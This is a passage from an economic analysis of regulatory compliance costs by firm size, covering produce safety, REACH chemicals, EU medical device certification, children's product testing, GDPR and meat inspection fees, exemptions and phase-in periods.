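| $25,000 to $250,000, partly exempt | $1,738 | 2.45% | $71,000 |
| $250,000 to $500,000, partly exempt | $1,738 | 0.51% | $341,000 |
| $25,000 to $250,000 | $5,560 | 6.77% | $82,000 |
| $250,000 to $500,000 | $21,136 | 6.04% | $350,000 |
| $500,000 to $700,000 | $24,360 | 4.17% | $584,000 |
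| $700,000 to $1 million | $25,451 | 3.07% | $829,000 |
| $1 million to $1.6 million | $27,315 | 2.19% | $1.2 million |
| $1.6 million to $3.45 million | $32,111 | 1.38% | $2.3 million |
| Over $3.45 million | $37,115 | 0.33% | $11.2 million |

Very small farms that must comply in full spend 6.8% of their sales on compliance, about twenty times the share that the largest farms spend. Two-thirds of the farms in the calculation are very small, but the largest farms account for nearly 59% of produce sales.

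Estimated costs also differ between crops and states because farm sizes differ. The cost is 0.3% of sales for romaine lettuce, which mostly comes from large farms, and 3.0% for snap beans. It is 0.6% in Arizona and 3.7% in Alabama. Bovay and colleagues did not look at whether some crops need more hand labour than others, so the estimates do not reflect differences in how crops are grown.

An elasticity summarises how fast the cost rises with sales. It is the percentage by which cost rises when sales rise by 1%. An elasticity of 1 would mean that every farm pays the same share of its sales, and 0 would mean that every farm pays the same amount. Comparing the very small farms that must comply in full with the largest farms gives:

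ln(37,115 / 5,560) / ln(11,200,000 / 82,000) = 1.90 / 4.92 ≈ 0.39

At this rate, doubling a farm's sales raises its compliance cost by about 31%.

But the elasticity varies sharply with farm size. It is about 0.92 between very small and small farms, so the cost rises almost in proportion to sales, but only about 0.16 between small farms and the largest. A farm with sales between $86,000 and $360,000 pays 6.6 cents more for each additional dollar of sales. Above $360,000 it pays less than half a cent more, and above $3.45 million it pays nothing more. On these figures, the rule is barely regressive among farms with sales from $86,000 to $360,000 and strongly regressive above that.

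The bend is probably partly due to the method. The FDA's three cost estimates were for farms with average sales of $86,000, $360,000 and $3.45 million, and Bovay and colleagues drew straight lines between them. They had no basis for estimating costs for farms with sales above $3.45 million and assumed that costs stop rising there. If costs kept rising at the previous rate, the average farm in the top class would pay about $71,800, or 0.6% of sales, and the overall elasticity would be about 0.52.

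There are other reasons to doubt that the cost levels off so much. Training and hygiene make up 59% of the FDA's total, and a farm with ten times as many workers has many more people to train. The FDA's final analysis also assumed that every farm has one water source, although the agency had earlier allowed for the extra tests that large farms with several sources need. The same calculation for cattle slaughter plants, based on spending reported in the meat survey, gives an elasticity of about 0.8, using pounds of output in place of sales. Farms differ from slaughterhouses, but the difference in results suggests that the forecast may exaggerate the advantage of the largest farms.

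### From forecasts to actual spending

Bovay and colleagues take the FDA's estimates of what each practice costs as given, and regard their own figures as upper bounds because they assumed that no farm followed any of the required practices before the rule, which is certainly wrong. In its own total, the FDA assumed that fewer than 3% of farms already complied with parts of the rule, but Bovay and colleagues cite evidence that the true share is much higher. In discussions summarised by the USDA Economic Research Service (2019), growers described a long history of safety standards set by commodity groups, states and commercial buyers.

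Surveys of growers can show what the practices actually cost. Astill, Minor and colleagues (2018), in *Before Implementation of the Food Safety Modernization Act's Produce Rule*, reported on a USDA survey of produce growers. According to The Packer's *Survey gives look at produce grower safety practices, costs*, it covered audits, training and costs, and ran alongside government surveys of chemical use on fruit in 2015 and vegetables in 2016. Adalja and Lichtenberg (2018), in *Produce growers' cost of complying with the Food Safety Modernization Act*, used their own national survey to examine small and medium-sized growers' complaint that the rule would be prohibitively expensive. They compared spending on the required practices across farm sizes, correcting for the possibility that farms that use a practice, or report what they spend on it, are not typical.

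Both surveys began before the rule took effect, so they measure what growers were spending without a federal requirement. They help show how the cost of each practice varies with farm size, but not how much the rule added to growers' spending. A large lettuce grower whose buyers already demanded safety audits may have needed to add little in 2018, while a small grower without such buyers may have had to adopt every required practice for the first time.

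## Chemicals, medical devices, children's products and data protection

Meat plants and farms mostly pay for safety rules per plant or per farm. Under other rules, firms pay for each chemical substance, medical device, toy design or collection of personal data. A firm's burden depends on how many of these it has and how much of each it sells, and only indirectly on its total size.

### Chemicals: sharing the cost of tests

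REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, dates from 2006. A firm that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its hazards. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. A test costs the same whoever orders it, so firms that register the same substance normally have to register jointly and share data.

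*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) governs how firms registering the same chemical share the costs. The firms negotiate an agreement that lists the cost of each item of data and of running the agreement. Each firm pays only for information that it must submit. If the firms cannot agree on a formula, they pay equal shares. When another firm joins later, the earlier firms get some of their money back.

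As an invented example, suppose four firms register the same substance, two in large volumes and two in small. All four need basic data, which cost €60,000 in total, and the two large-volume firms also need further tests, which cost €400,000 in total. If the firms that need each set of data split its cost equally, each small-volume firm pays €15,000 and each large-volume firm pays €215,000. If a fifth firm later registers a small volume, it pays €12,000, which refunds €3,000 to each of the other four.

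Under the tonnage bands, the cost rises with output only in steps. A firm that makes 110 tonnes needs the same standard data as one that makes 900, so if they split the cost equally, the first pays about eight times as much per tonne. The number of registrants can matter even more. If a hundred firms split the €60,000 cost of the basic data equally, each pays €600, while the only producer of a speciality chemical pays the full amount.

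Newcomers depend on the firms that already hold the data. After the registration deadlines of 2010 and 2013, the Commission concluded that data sharing had fallen short of expectations and that this had been "especially prejudicial" to small and medium-sized firms. It gave no cost figure, but its conclusion explains several of the 2016 rules. A newcomer can demand an itemised bill even if the existing members have agreed to do without one. The existing members also cannot charge a newcomer for establishing that its substance is the same as theirs. A firm that does not need the animal tests can submit its own data separately, within the same registration.

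Small firms also pay lower registration fees. After a review of REACH in 2013, the Commission increased the discounts to 35% for medium-sized firms, 65% for small firms and 95% for firms with fewer than ten staff. Under the 2015 fee schedule, joint registration of 1 to 10 tonnes cost a large firm €1,304 and a firm with fewer than ten staff €65. The discount does not apply to the test data, so a firm of that size in the example would save €1,239 on the fee but still owe €15,000 for its share of the tests.

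A manufacturer outside the EU cannot register a substance itself. Its European importers can each register, or it can appoint an "only representative", a person or company based in the EU that takes over the importers' registration duties. The importers then have only the lighter duties of ordinary users of the chemical, and the manufacturer need not reveal its formula to them. The representative's fee is largely a fixed cost for the manufacturer. The representative must also add up the volumes it covers. Three importers that bring in 40 tonnes each fall into the 10-to-100-tonne band, but a representative covering all 120 tonnes falls into the next band and must supply more data. The discount on registration fees depends on the size of the foreign manufacturer, so a multinational cannot obtain it by appointing a small consultancy as its representative.

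### Medical devices: the queue for certifiers

In 2017 the EU replaced its rules on medical devices after a series of scandals. The best known involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The new law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and a companion law covers diagnostic products such as blood tests. Except for most of the lowest-risk devices, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices.

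The certifiers themselves needed fresh approval under the new law, and getting it took a median of about 1,000 days, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices and Regulation (EU)2017/746* (2025). The number of approved certifiers rose from 18 in 2020 to 42 in 2023, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' association. These counts exaggerate the growth in capacity, because most certifiers handle few devices. Of Team-NB's 41 members, 33 had issued fewer than 300 certificates each by the end of 2025, and two had issued more than 1,000.

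The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission paid for, surveys every certifier several times a year. The Austrian National Public Health Institute also surveys manufacturers. The two groups give different accounts of how long it takes to get from a signed contract to a certificate for both a device and the manufacturer's quality system:

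| Time, as of October 2025 | Share of certifiers | Share of manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 0% | 6% |
| 6 to 12 months | 11% | 18% |
| 13 to 18 months | 53% | 21% |
| 19 to 24 months | 28% | 21% |
| Over 24 months | 8% | 33% |

Part of the difference may arise because each certifier gives one typical time, so a certifier with ten certificates counts as much as one with a thousand. If the busiest certifiers are also the slowest, most manufacturers wait longer than the typical certifier reports. The table also leaves out the time before the contract. For 44% of manufacturers, preparing an application took 6 to 12 months, and 42% then waited more than three months for a contract.

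By February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications under the MDR and certifiers had issued 18,010 certificates. Subtracting one total from the other doesn't give the number of applications still waiting, because the first includes refused and withdrawn applications and 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates. The trend is more informative, with the number of applications hardly changing from June 2025 to February 2026 while certifiers issued about 3,200 certificates.

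The shortage of certifiers was probably worst in the early years. In 2023, 20% of the manufacturers surveyed needed a contract with a certifier and had none, compared with 7% in 2025. In the February 2026 survey, certifiers gave lack of staff as the reason for turning applicants away 30 times out of 524, compared with 156 for applications outside their field and 131 for incomplete applications. But an overstretched certifier may take longer instead of refusing applicants, so these figures do not show that the shortage is over.

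Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of 52 certifiers said that more than half of the applications they received were complete, and the Commission attributes certification time almost equally to manufacturers and certifiers. Small firms are at a disadvantage here because they are less likely to employ someone who knows what a complete application requires.

For a new firm, delay can cost many times as much as the certifier's bill. A start-up that spends €80,000 a month on wages and rent (an invented figure) and waits 18 months for its first certificate spends €1.44 million before it can sell anything in the EU. An established manufacturer waiting just as long still has income from its other devices.

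### What a certificate costs

The Commission's evaluation and the institute's later survey of manufacturers roughly agree on certifiers' fees but differ widely on the total cost, which includes staff time, documents and clinical data. The Commission's figures are for the latest certificate each manufacturer obtained, and the institute's are for an initial certificate:

| Type of certificate | Commission, average | Institute, average | Institute, median |
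|---|---|---|---|
| Quality system: total cost | €882,988 | €88,867 | €50,000 |
| Quality system: certifier's fees | €48,968 | €56,872 | €32,500 |
| Product: total cost | €385,617 | €194,785 | €100,000 |
| Product: certifier's fees | €68,309 | €83,782 | €50,000 |

Firms can take fees from invoices, but they have to estimate how much of their engineers' time went into a certificate. A few very large answers can also greatly raise an average. The institute excluded quality-system costs above €1 million, which explains at least part of the tenfold gap in the first row. Among diagnostic products, a single certificate that cost €5.5 million and covered many devices raised the Commission's average from about €132,000 to €1.2 million. The medians are therefore a better guide to what a typical manufacturer pays.

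MedTech Europe (2025), the industry's trade association, reports that certification and maintenance costs have risen by up to 100% or more compared with the old rules. This is the upper end of what its members reported and gives little indication of the typical increase.

Large device manufacturers paid 165% more than small and medium-sized ones for their latest quality-system certificate. The Commission could not determine whether this was due to riskier devices or firm size, and it could not compare the cost with sales. But if a large firm pays 2.65 times as much as a smaller one and has more than 2.65 times the sales, the certificate costs it a smaller share of its sales. Large firms may hold more certificates, which would narrow that gap.

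It is more useful to compare the cost of a certificate with the sales of the devices it covers. A product certificate lasts at most five years under the 2017 rules. Spread over that period at 5% interest, the median cost of €100,000 comes to about €22,000 a year, and median maintenance costs add another €30,000 a year. The total of €52,000 is 26% of sales for a device that brings in €200,000 a year and 0.26% for one that brings in €20 million, regardless of the manufacturer's size.

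### Withdrawn devices

Manufacturers' decisions to drop devices fit that arithmetic. Of the 152 device makers in the institute's survey, 73 (48%) had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. Among their main reasons, 46 said that revenue did not justify the cost of reapproval and 37 cited low sales. But 16 were replacing the devices with newer ones and 14 cited products at the end of their life, so some of these withdrawals would have happened anyway. Only five of the 73 said that the withdrawals affected devices for rare conditions or other niche uses.

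These figures combine firms of all sizes. Trade associations helped distribute the questionnaire, and manufacturers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer it, while those that had closed could not. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that a study by the consultancy EY found that 17% of manufacturers had stopped producing devices entirely. That study relied partly on an online survey, which has similar problems.

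The Commission concludes that nobody can yet credibly estimate how much the rules alone have reduced the supply of devices. The EU had no complete count of devices before the rules changed, and its new database is still incomplete. Hospitals report shortages, but supply chain disruptions also cause them.

Large firms may respond to the rules by launching elsewhere first. Medical Device Network's *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU's IVDR and MDR compliance* cites a MedTech Europe survey of 138 device makers, which found that the choice of the EU for a first launch had fallen by 33% among large manufacturers and 19% among small and medium-sized ones. A large company with offices on several continents can start in the United States more easily than a small one. The larger fall among large firms may reflect this flexibility, and doesn't necessarily mean that the rules cost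 them more.

### Extended deadlines and the reform proposal

The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. As the queue grew, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, manufacturers generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024, and applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June of that year.

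The extra time protects only firms that already had devices on the market. They can continue to sell under their old certificates, while a start-up with a new device has to finish the certification process before its first sale. The established firms have progressed unevenly. By October 2025, 35% of the manufacturers surveyed had certified more than nine-tenths of the products they planned to keep, and 38% had certified a tenth or less.

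In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed simplifying both device laws. It described the repeated extensions as a short-term solution that left the structural problems in place, and noted that small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. A separate measure, Regulation 2026/977, sets the first maximum times for certifiers' work, according to *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a page by I3CGlobal, a consultancy that sells help with certification. Time limits would most help firms with no other device to sell, unless certifiers meet them by refusing more incomplete applications.

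### Children's products: a test for every design

In 2007 American companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. Under the Act, a company that makes or imports products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under must have an approved outside laboratory test them against each safety rule that applies. It must test again when it changes the design or materials in a way that could affect safety, and usually at least once a year while production continues.

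Testing costs depend on the number of designs, so the cost per toy falls as a company makes more copies of each design. If testing a design costs $600 (an invented figure), a company that sells 200,000 copies of one doll pays 0.3 cents per doll. A workshop that makes 30 designs and sells 40 of each pays $18,000 for 1,200 toys, or $15 per toy. If each toy sells for $40, testing costs the workshop 37.5% of its revenue.

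Several rules reduce that cost. The workshop can rely on a paint supplier's test instead of testing the same paint on 30 toys. It also doesn't need lead tests for materials such as untreated wood and cotton, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission has found to be safely below the limit.

In 2011 Congress added relief for "small batch" manufacturers. To qualify, a company must register with the Commission each year, have had no more than $1 million in revenue from consumer products in the previous year (adjusted for inflation), and have made no more than 7,500 units of the product. It can then skip outside testing for some rules, including the general toy standard and the limits on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It must still meet those rules and issue a certificate for each product. Outside testing is still required for the hazards Congress considered most serious, such as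 lead paint, small parts children could choke on, and unsafe cribs.

Large manufacturers can also save money by testing products in their own laboratories. The Commission can approve a company's laboratory if it is protected from pressure by the rest of the company, and in 2009 it approved laboratories owned by Mattel, one of the companies behind the 2007 recalls. If, for example, a company's laboratory costs $500,000 a year to run plus $100 per test, and an outside laboratory charges $600 per test, the company's own laboratory is cheaper above 1,000 tests a year, which is more than any small workshop will need.

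### Data protection: effects on software firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a privacy law rather than a safety rule. It has applied since May 2018 to organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including many based elsewhere. Websites, app stores and cloud services keep detailed records of what firms do, so economists could measure responses to the GDPR that would be hard to observe in an industry such as meat processing.

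In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration, measured by an index based on the squares of vendors' market shares, rose by 17%. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

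Small vendors can lose business this way even if their own compliance costs are low, because a website can be liable for what its vendors do with personal data and may feel safer with a well-known company. The study shows a sudden shift towards large vendors. The overall effects disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger effects in Google's app store. From data on 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019, they estimated that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the entry of new apps. Losing apps that few people used may have done little harm, but the fall in entry matters more because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. Their model of the market implies that, in the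 long run, consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy. These results rely heavily on timing, because apps available worldwide can have European users, which left no clearly unaffected group for comparison.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms, which were subject to the GDPR, with similar American ones. The European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. The economists estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% increase in the price of data. For a firm that spends 5% of its budget on data, that would raise total costs by at most 1%. Because this cost grows with the amount of data a firm uses, it falls hardest on data-intensive firms, large or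 small.

Profits, however, fell more at small technology companies. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper by Frey, Presidente and Chinchih Chen, compared firms around the world by how much their industries sold to the EU. Among exposed firms, profits fell by an average of 8% and sales by 2%. The fall in profits was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. For a firm with a 10% profit margin, an 8% fall in profits equals 0.8% of sales.

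Fixed costs, such as legal advice and redesigned software, could explain this gap between small and large technology companies, as could customers' preference for big vendors. The profit figures do not distinguish between these two explanations. A higher price for data alone would not produce such a gap.

### What the cost attaches to

| Regime | Main driver of cost | Where cost is highest relative to sales |
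|---|---|---|
| REACH | Each substance, by tonnage band | Firms low in a band; substances with few registrants |
| Medical devices | Each certificate, plus the wait for a certifier | Slow-selling devices; start-ups with nothing else to sell |
| Children's products | Each design | Makers of many designs in short runs |
| GDPR | Each unit of data, plus fixed costs per firm | Data-intensive firms; small technology companies |

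Small firms need different kinds of relief in each case. Lower fees do little for a small chemical producer whose main expense is test data, and nothing for a start-up whose main problem is delay. Frontier AI developers could face similar delays if a law required audits that only a few evaluators were qualified to carry out.

Relief based on a firm's size also does not help a large company's slow-selling products. The company can usually afford the certificate, but it has no commercial reason to buy one if sales will not cover the cost. If it withdraws the product, much of the harm falls on the people who used it, such as patients who need an implant in an unusual size.

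## Inspection fees, exemptions and phase-in periods

The discounts on REACH fees and the relief for small-batch toy makers are deliberate choices about who pays for safety. Lawmakers can also change how they charge for inspections, which firms a duty covers and when it starts. Lower fees for some firms shift costs to other firms or to taxpayers without changing the safety duty, while an exemption removes some or all of the duty along with its cost.

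### Four ways to pay for an inspector

Meat inspection shows the effect of fees clearly because officials spend many hours in each plant. Suppose a small plant slaughters 1,000 cattle a year and needs 400 hours of an official vet's time, while a large plant slaughters 100,000 and needs 2,000 hours from vets and 8,000 from less qualified inspectors. These quantities are invented. The Food Standards Agency's *Charges for controls in meat premises* (2026) gives the British hourly rates for 2026/27 as £79.60 for a vet and £48.50 for an inspector. At these rates, inspection costs £31,840 a year at the small plant and £547,200 at the large one. The first three designs below recover that whole cost from the two plants.

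| Fee design | Small plant pays | Per animal | Large plant pays | Per animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | £289,520 | £289.52 | £289,520 | £2.90 |
| Hourly charge | £31,840 | £31.84 | £547,200 | £5.47 |
| Charge per animal | £5,733 | £5.73 | £573,307 | £5.73 |
| Tax funding | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

A flat fee on this scale would close the small plant. Governments mostly use flat fees for minor services. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), for example, charges £365.80 for an advisory visit before a plant seeks approval.

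The hourly charge is regressive because vets at small plants spend much of the day waiting for the next animal. But it also gives plants a reason to use officials' time well, because the FSA bills them for hours lost to problems such as late deliveries or badly maintained machinery.

A charge per animal removes the gap, but the large plant then pays £26,107 more than its inspections cost, and a plant that keeps inspectors waiting pays nothing extra. British meat firms have often asked for such a charge. The Food Standards Agency objects in its *Consultation response* (2026) that the legal rates per animal have not changed since 2017 and now fall far short of costs. Using them would raise the public subsidy from £11.8 million a year to more than £40 million, and most of the extra money would go to larger plants.

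The two methods can also be combined. From 2001 to 2009, British plants paid the lower of the hourly charge and the charge per animal, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Consultation on proposals for a revised system of financial support for abattoirs* (2026). At the rates in the table, the small plant would pay per animal, the large one would pay by the hour, and taxpayers would cover the £26,107 shortfall.

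### American plants pay only for overtime

In the United States, the government pays for meat and poultry inspection during regular hours, and plants pay for inspection during overtime and on holidays. *2026 Rate Changes for the Basetime, Overtime, Holiday, Laboratory Services* (2026), from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), keeps the hourly rates at $89.68 for overtime and $106.32 for holidays. FSIS's formula would have raised them to $97.04 and $115.28, but the agency doubted that the formula still reflected its costs.

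In March 2026 FSIS cut these fees by 30% for small plants and 75% for very small ones (FSIS, *Constituent Update*, 2026). A very small plant that uses 500 hours of overtime a year would pay $11,210 instead of $44,840. The cut applied only to the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and FSIS paid for it with $20 million left over from other commitments. Plants affiliated with large or multi-plant corporations did not qualify.

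Relief of this kind depends on how the agency defines "small". FSIS still uses definitions from 1996, based on the number of employees, and in the same month it asked for comments on whether to also consider production volume and ownership.

### The British dispute over small abattoirs

British meat plants pay for inspection by the hour, with a discount. A plant that slaughters cattle, sheep or pigs gets 90% off its first 240 hours each year, 75% off the next 552 and nothing off the rest. Plants of every size get these discounts.

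In the example, the discount cuts the small plant's bill to £5,094, or £5.09 per animal, and the large plant's to £497,052, or £4.97 per animal. This almost closes the gap in cost per animal, but the large plant receives £50,148 of public money and the small one £26,746. Across England and Wales, the discount came to £14.9 million in 2025/26 and the industry paid about 75% of the £58.9 million total cost, according to Food Manufacture's *FSA debates the future of Meat Charging Discount Regime* (2025).

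The FSA's board decided in June 2025 to keep supporting small abattoirs, and the agency now wants to stop automatic support for large ones. *Evaluation of the Meat Charging Discount Regime* (Cooper, 2026) sets out the current proposal, which measures size in livestock units. A cow counts as one unit, a pig as 0.2 and a sheep as 0.1. Plants that handle up to 1,000 units a year would get a 90% discount on all their inspection hours. The discount would then shrink steadily to zero at 10,000 units, or at a lower limit if budgets are tight. Raising the upper limit to 10,000 from the 5,000 first proposed would increase support for 81 plants and cost an estimated £1.9 million more. Ministers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have the final say.

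Under this proposal the small plant in the example would pay £3,184 and the large one the full £547,200. The subsidy for the two together would fall from £76,894 to £28,656. The FSA says that the hourly charge can burden small plants up to nine times as much as large ones. At that extreme, a 90% discount would roughly equalise the burden. The gap in the example is narrower, so the small plant would pay less per animal than the large one, £3.18 against £5.47.

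Large processors object to losing their share of the discount. Their trade body, the BMPA, says that large plants process about 90% of the meat eaten in the UK (*FSA small abattoir support welcome*, 2026). A rival association representing independent suppliers warned that abattoirs "will close", The Grocer reported. Meat Management reported its earlier claim that 40% of small and medium-sized abattoirs would close, but that claim was about abolishing the discount altogether. Neither association is a neutral source. Respondents to the consultation also predicted higher prices for consumers, but the FSA judged the evidence for this "largely speculative".

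The charges are also in dispute. Vet charges rose by more than 20% for 2026/27 (FarmingUK, *More than 20% hike in vet inspection fees sparks abattoir concerns*). In June 2026 the High Court ruled that the FSA had unlawfully included some costs in its hourly rates (Whitworth 2026, *FSA’s meat inspection charges found to be ‘unlawful’*). The FSA is seeking permission to appeal. If the rates are too high, a plant with no discount overpays ten times as much per hour as one with a 90% discount.

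A plant's discount also depends on how the FSA converts animals into units. The FSA took its limit of 1,000 units from a law that counts an adult sheep as 0.05 units, half the agency's figure. A plant that kills 20,000 adult sheep a year has 1,000 units under that law and would get a 90% discount, but the FSA would count 2,000 units and give an 80% discount. The agency replies that more detailed conversion rates would require plants to report more data and would barely improve the match between units and inspection hours.

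### Exempting farms that sell locally

American lawmakers went further for some produce farms and removed most of the duty. The Tester-Hagan exemption, named after the senators who proposed it, applies to farms whose food sales average less than $500,000 a year over three years. All food counts towards the limit, so a dairy farm with a small vegetable plot may be too big to qualify. More than half of the farm's food sales must go to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles. The farm must show its name and address on a label or at the point of sale, and the FDA can withdraw the exemption for safety reasons.

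The exemption can be worth a lot to a farm close to one of its limits. Bovay and colleagues forecast that it saves a farm with produce sales of $250,000 to $500,000 an average of about $19,400 a year. Suppose a farm sells $400,000 of vegetables, 45% of them to local buyers. It could qualify by moving a little over $20,000 of sales from a distant wholesaler to a farmers' market.

Adalja and Lichtenberg examined how this exemption fits growers' actual costs. They surveyed 394 growers about the 2014 season, at eight growers' conferences and through growers' association email lists. A third belonged to sustainable farming organisations. The growers reported whether they tested water and crops, checked fields for animals, sanitised containers and kept records, and what most of these practices cost. Because the growers volunteered, they may have been more careful than average. Their farms were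 also larger than those in the national census, and relatively few were in the regions that grow most American produce.

Spending per acre fell as farms got larger. For example, two hours a week of record-keeping takes 20 times as much time per acre on a 5-acre farm as on a 100-acre farm. The economists also found some evidence that sustainable growers spent more than conventional ones on many practices. In a 2015 version of the study, Adalja and Lichtenberg's *Impacts of the Food Safety Modernization Act on On-Farm Food Safety Practices*, most growers already used most of the practices in the proposed rule, and farm size made no difference. Most of the small and sustainable growers in the sample would have been exempt.

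The economists then simulated stricter exemptions. They varied the revenue limit and the required share of direct sales, and calculated what each practice would cost a farm with revenue exactly at the new limit. Because spending per acre rises as farms get smaller, lowering the revenue limit extends the rule to farms with a heavier burden than any it covered before. Raising the required share of direct sales extends it even to farms well below the revenue limit if they sell a large part of their crop to wholesalers.

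### When lighter rules are efficient

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985), by William Brock and David Evans, gives the classic economic argument for exempting small firms. If compliance and government supervision each have a fixed cost per firm, covering a very small firm can cost society more than the harm it prevents.

A simplified version of the argument gives a formula. Let F be the firm's fixed cost, E the government's cost of supervising it, v the variable cost per dollar of sales and h the harm prevented per dollar of sales. Covering a firm with sales S is worthwhile if hS is greater than F + E + vS, which means:

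S > (F + E) / (h − v)

If supervision costs $5,000 a year in the earlier example, where F = $50,000 and v = 0.2%, a rule that prevents harm worth 1% of sales has benefits greater than its costs only for firms with sales above about $6.9 million. If the product is more dangerous and the rule prevents harm worth 5% of sales, that threshold drops to about $1.1 million. A single definition of "small business" for every safety law is therefore hard to defend.

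### The cost of growing past a limit

A size threshold is a level of sales, staff or, in some AI laws, computing power, above which a duty applies. Suppose the rule in the example exempts firms with sales below $1 million, and that firms make a profit of 10% of sales before compliance costs. A firm just below the threshold earns almost $100,000. At $1 million, it pays $52,000 for compliance and its profit drops to $48,000. It does not earn $100,000 again until its sales reach about $1.53 million. A firm just below the threshold that expects to grow by a fifth would earn more by turning orders away or splitting into two companies.

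The best-known evidence that firms respond to such limits comes from France, where many duties begin at 50 employees, including a works council and a stricter procedure for large layoffs. Using data from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that firms cluster just below 50 employees. They estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the economy loses 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly and 1.3% if they adjust fully. Workers lose the most, while small firms gain.

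These are mainly labour rules, so the figures do not apply to product safety. The French duties act much like a tax on every worker, whereas a safety plan is largely a fixed cost that matters less as the firm grows. Some of the clustering may also be due to misreporting, because a firm with 51 employees has a reason to report 49.

Lawmakers can soften the jump in fees by phasing the cost in as a plant grows. Under the British proposal with the higher limit, a plant that handles q units gets a discount of 1 − q/10,000. Suppose the undiscounted inspection fee is £10 per unit. If a 90% discount ended abruptly at 10,000 units, a plant's yearly bill would jump from £10,000 to £100,000 when it crossed the limit. The gradual reduction avoids that jump, but growing still costs more than the £10 fee suggests. A plant with 8,000 units pays £64,000 and one with 9,000 pays £81,000, so each additional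 unit costs £17 on average.

Many plants and trade bodies that answered the consultation feared that the original limit of 5,000 units would discourage growth. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) modelled a higher limit and concluded that it was unlikely to discourage growth. The real effect is probably smaller than the modelled one, because busier plants usually make better use of inspectors' hours and the FSA would average a plant's size over three years.

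### Does a small firm pose a smaller risk?

The formula above already assumes that each dollar of sales carries the same risk at every firm. A small firm causes less total harm because it sells less, while the fixed cost of preventing that harm stays the same. Critics of exemptions therefore do not refute Brock and Evans when they argue that small farms should follow the same rules because contaminated spinach from a small farm makes a customer just as ill.

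The case for exemptions is much weaker if small firms are more dangerous per dollar of sales, for example because their staff have no hygiene training. The 2015 finding that small farms were as likely as large ones to use safety practices is mildly reassuring, though the farms studied were volunteers. Risk also depends on where the food goes. A wholesaler may mix one farm's lettuce with that of twenty others, which spreads any contamination and makes it harder to trace. Unlike a simple cap on sales, the Tester-Hagan exemption limits that danger by requiring local sales and a name on the stall.

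Critics also say that exemptions achieve little because buyers demand certification anyway. A farm that supplies a supermarket chain may have to meet private standards even if the law exempts it, and these can be expensive. Adalja and Lichtenberg cite a survey of 49 Californian growers whose seasonal food safety costs more than doubled after the state's leafy greens industry adopted its own standards. Among small and medium-sized growers in Vermont, certification in good agricultural practices cost $37 to $54 per acre.

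But exempt and very small growers in the 2014 survey made about three-quarters of their sales directly to consumers, who never ask for a certificate, so the exemption removes a real cost for them. Both the rule and the exemption change much less for a farm whose buyers already require audits.

### More time and shared work

Lawmakers can hold small firms to the same rule but give them longer to comply. Under the FDA's 2014 proposal for the Produce Rule, farms with produce sales above $500,000 had two years after the rule took effect, those with $250,000 to $500,000 had three, and very small farms had four. All had two more years to meet the water standards. The extra time lets a small farm replace equipment when it wears out and copy methods that larger farms have already tried.

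However, a delay does little to reduce recurring costs. If a farm faces a permanent cost of $5,560 a year, a two-year delay reduces the present value of the total by only about 9%, at an interest rate of 5%. Once the last deadline passes, the cost is as regressive as it would have been without the delay.

Governments can also do some of the work once for many firms. In June, FSIS (2026) described a support plan that would give small meat plants simpler guidance, more training and easier ways to get answers and appeal decisions, without changing safety standards or inspection. A trade association can also share work among firms by writing a model safety plan. If it spends $200,000 on a HACCP plan for small smokehouses and 400 of them adapt it, the plan costs $500 per smokehouse. Each plant still has to check the plan against its own layout and products, since a copied plan can miss a hazard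 that the original plant did not have.

Model plans can save firms only what they would spend on planning, which may not be much. In the 2004 meat survey, the average cattle slaughter plant spent about 40 times as much on property and equipment as on writing its plans. Help with equipment requires public money. In *Smaller Farms Likely to Face Higher Food Safety Compliance Costs* (2018), the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, an advocacy group for small farms, backed a proposal in Congress to spend up to $5.25 million a year on sharing the cost of safety equipment and certification. Complying with the full Produce Rule is forecast to cost a very small farm $5,560, so $5.25 million would cover the full cost for about 940 such farms, or half the cost for about 1,900.

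## Prices, closures and market concentration

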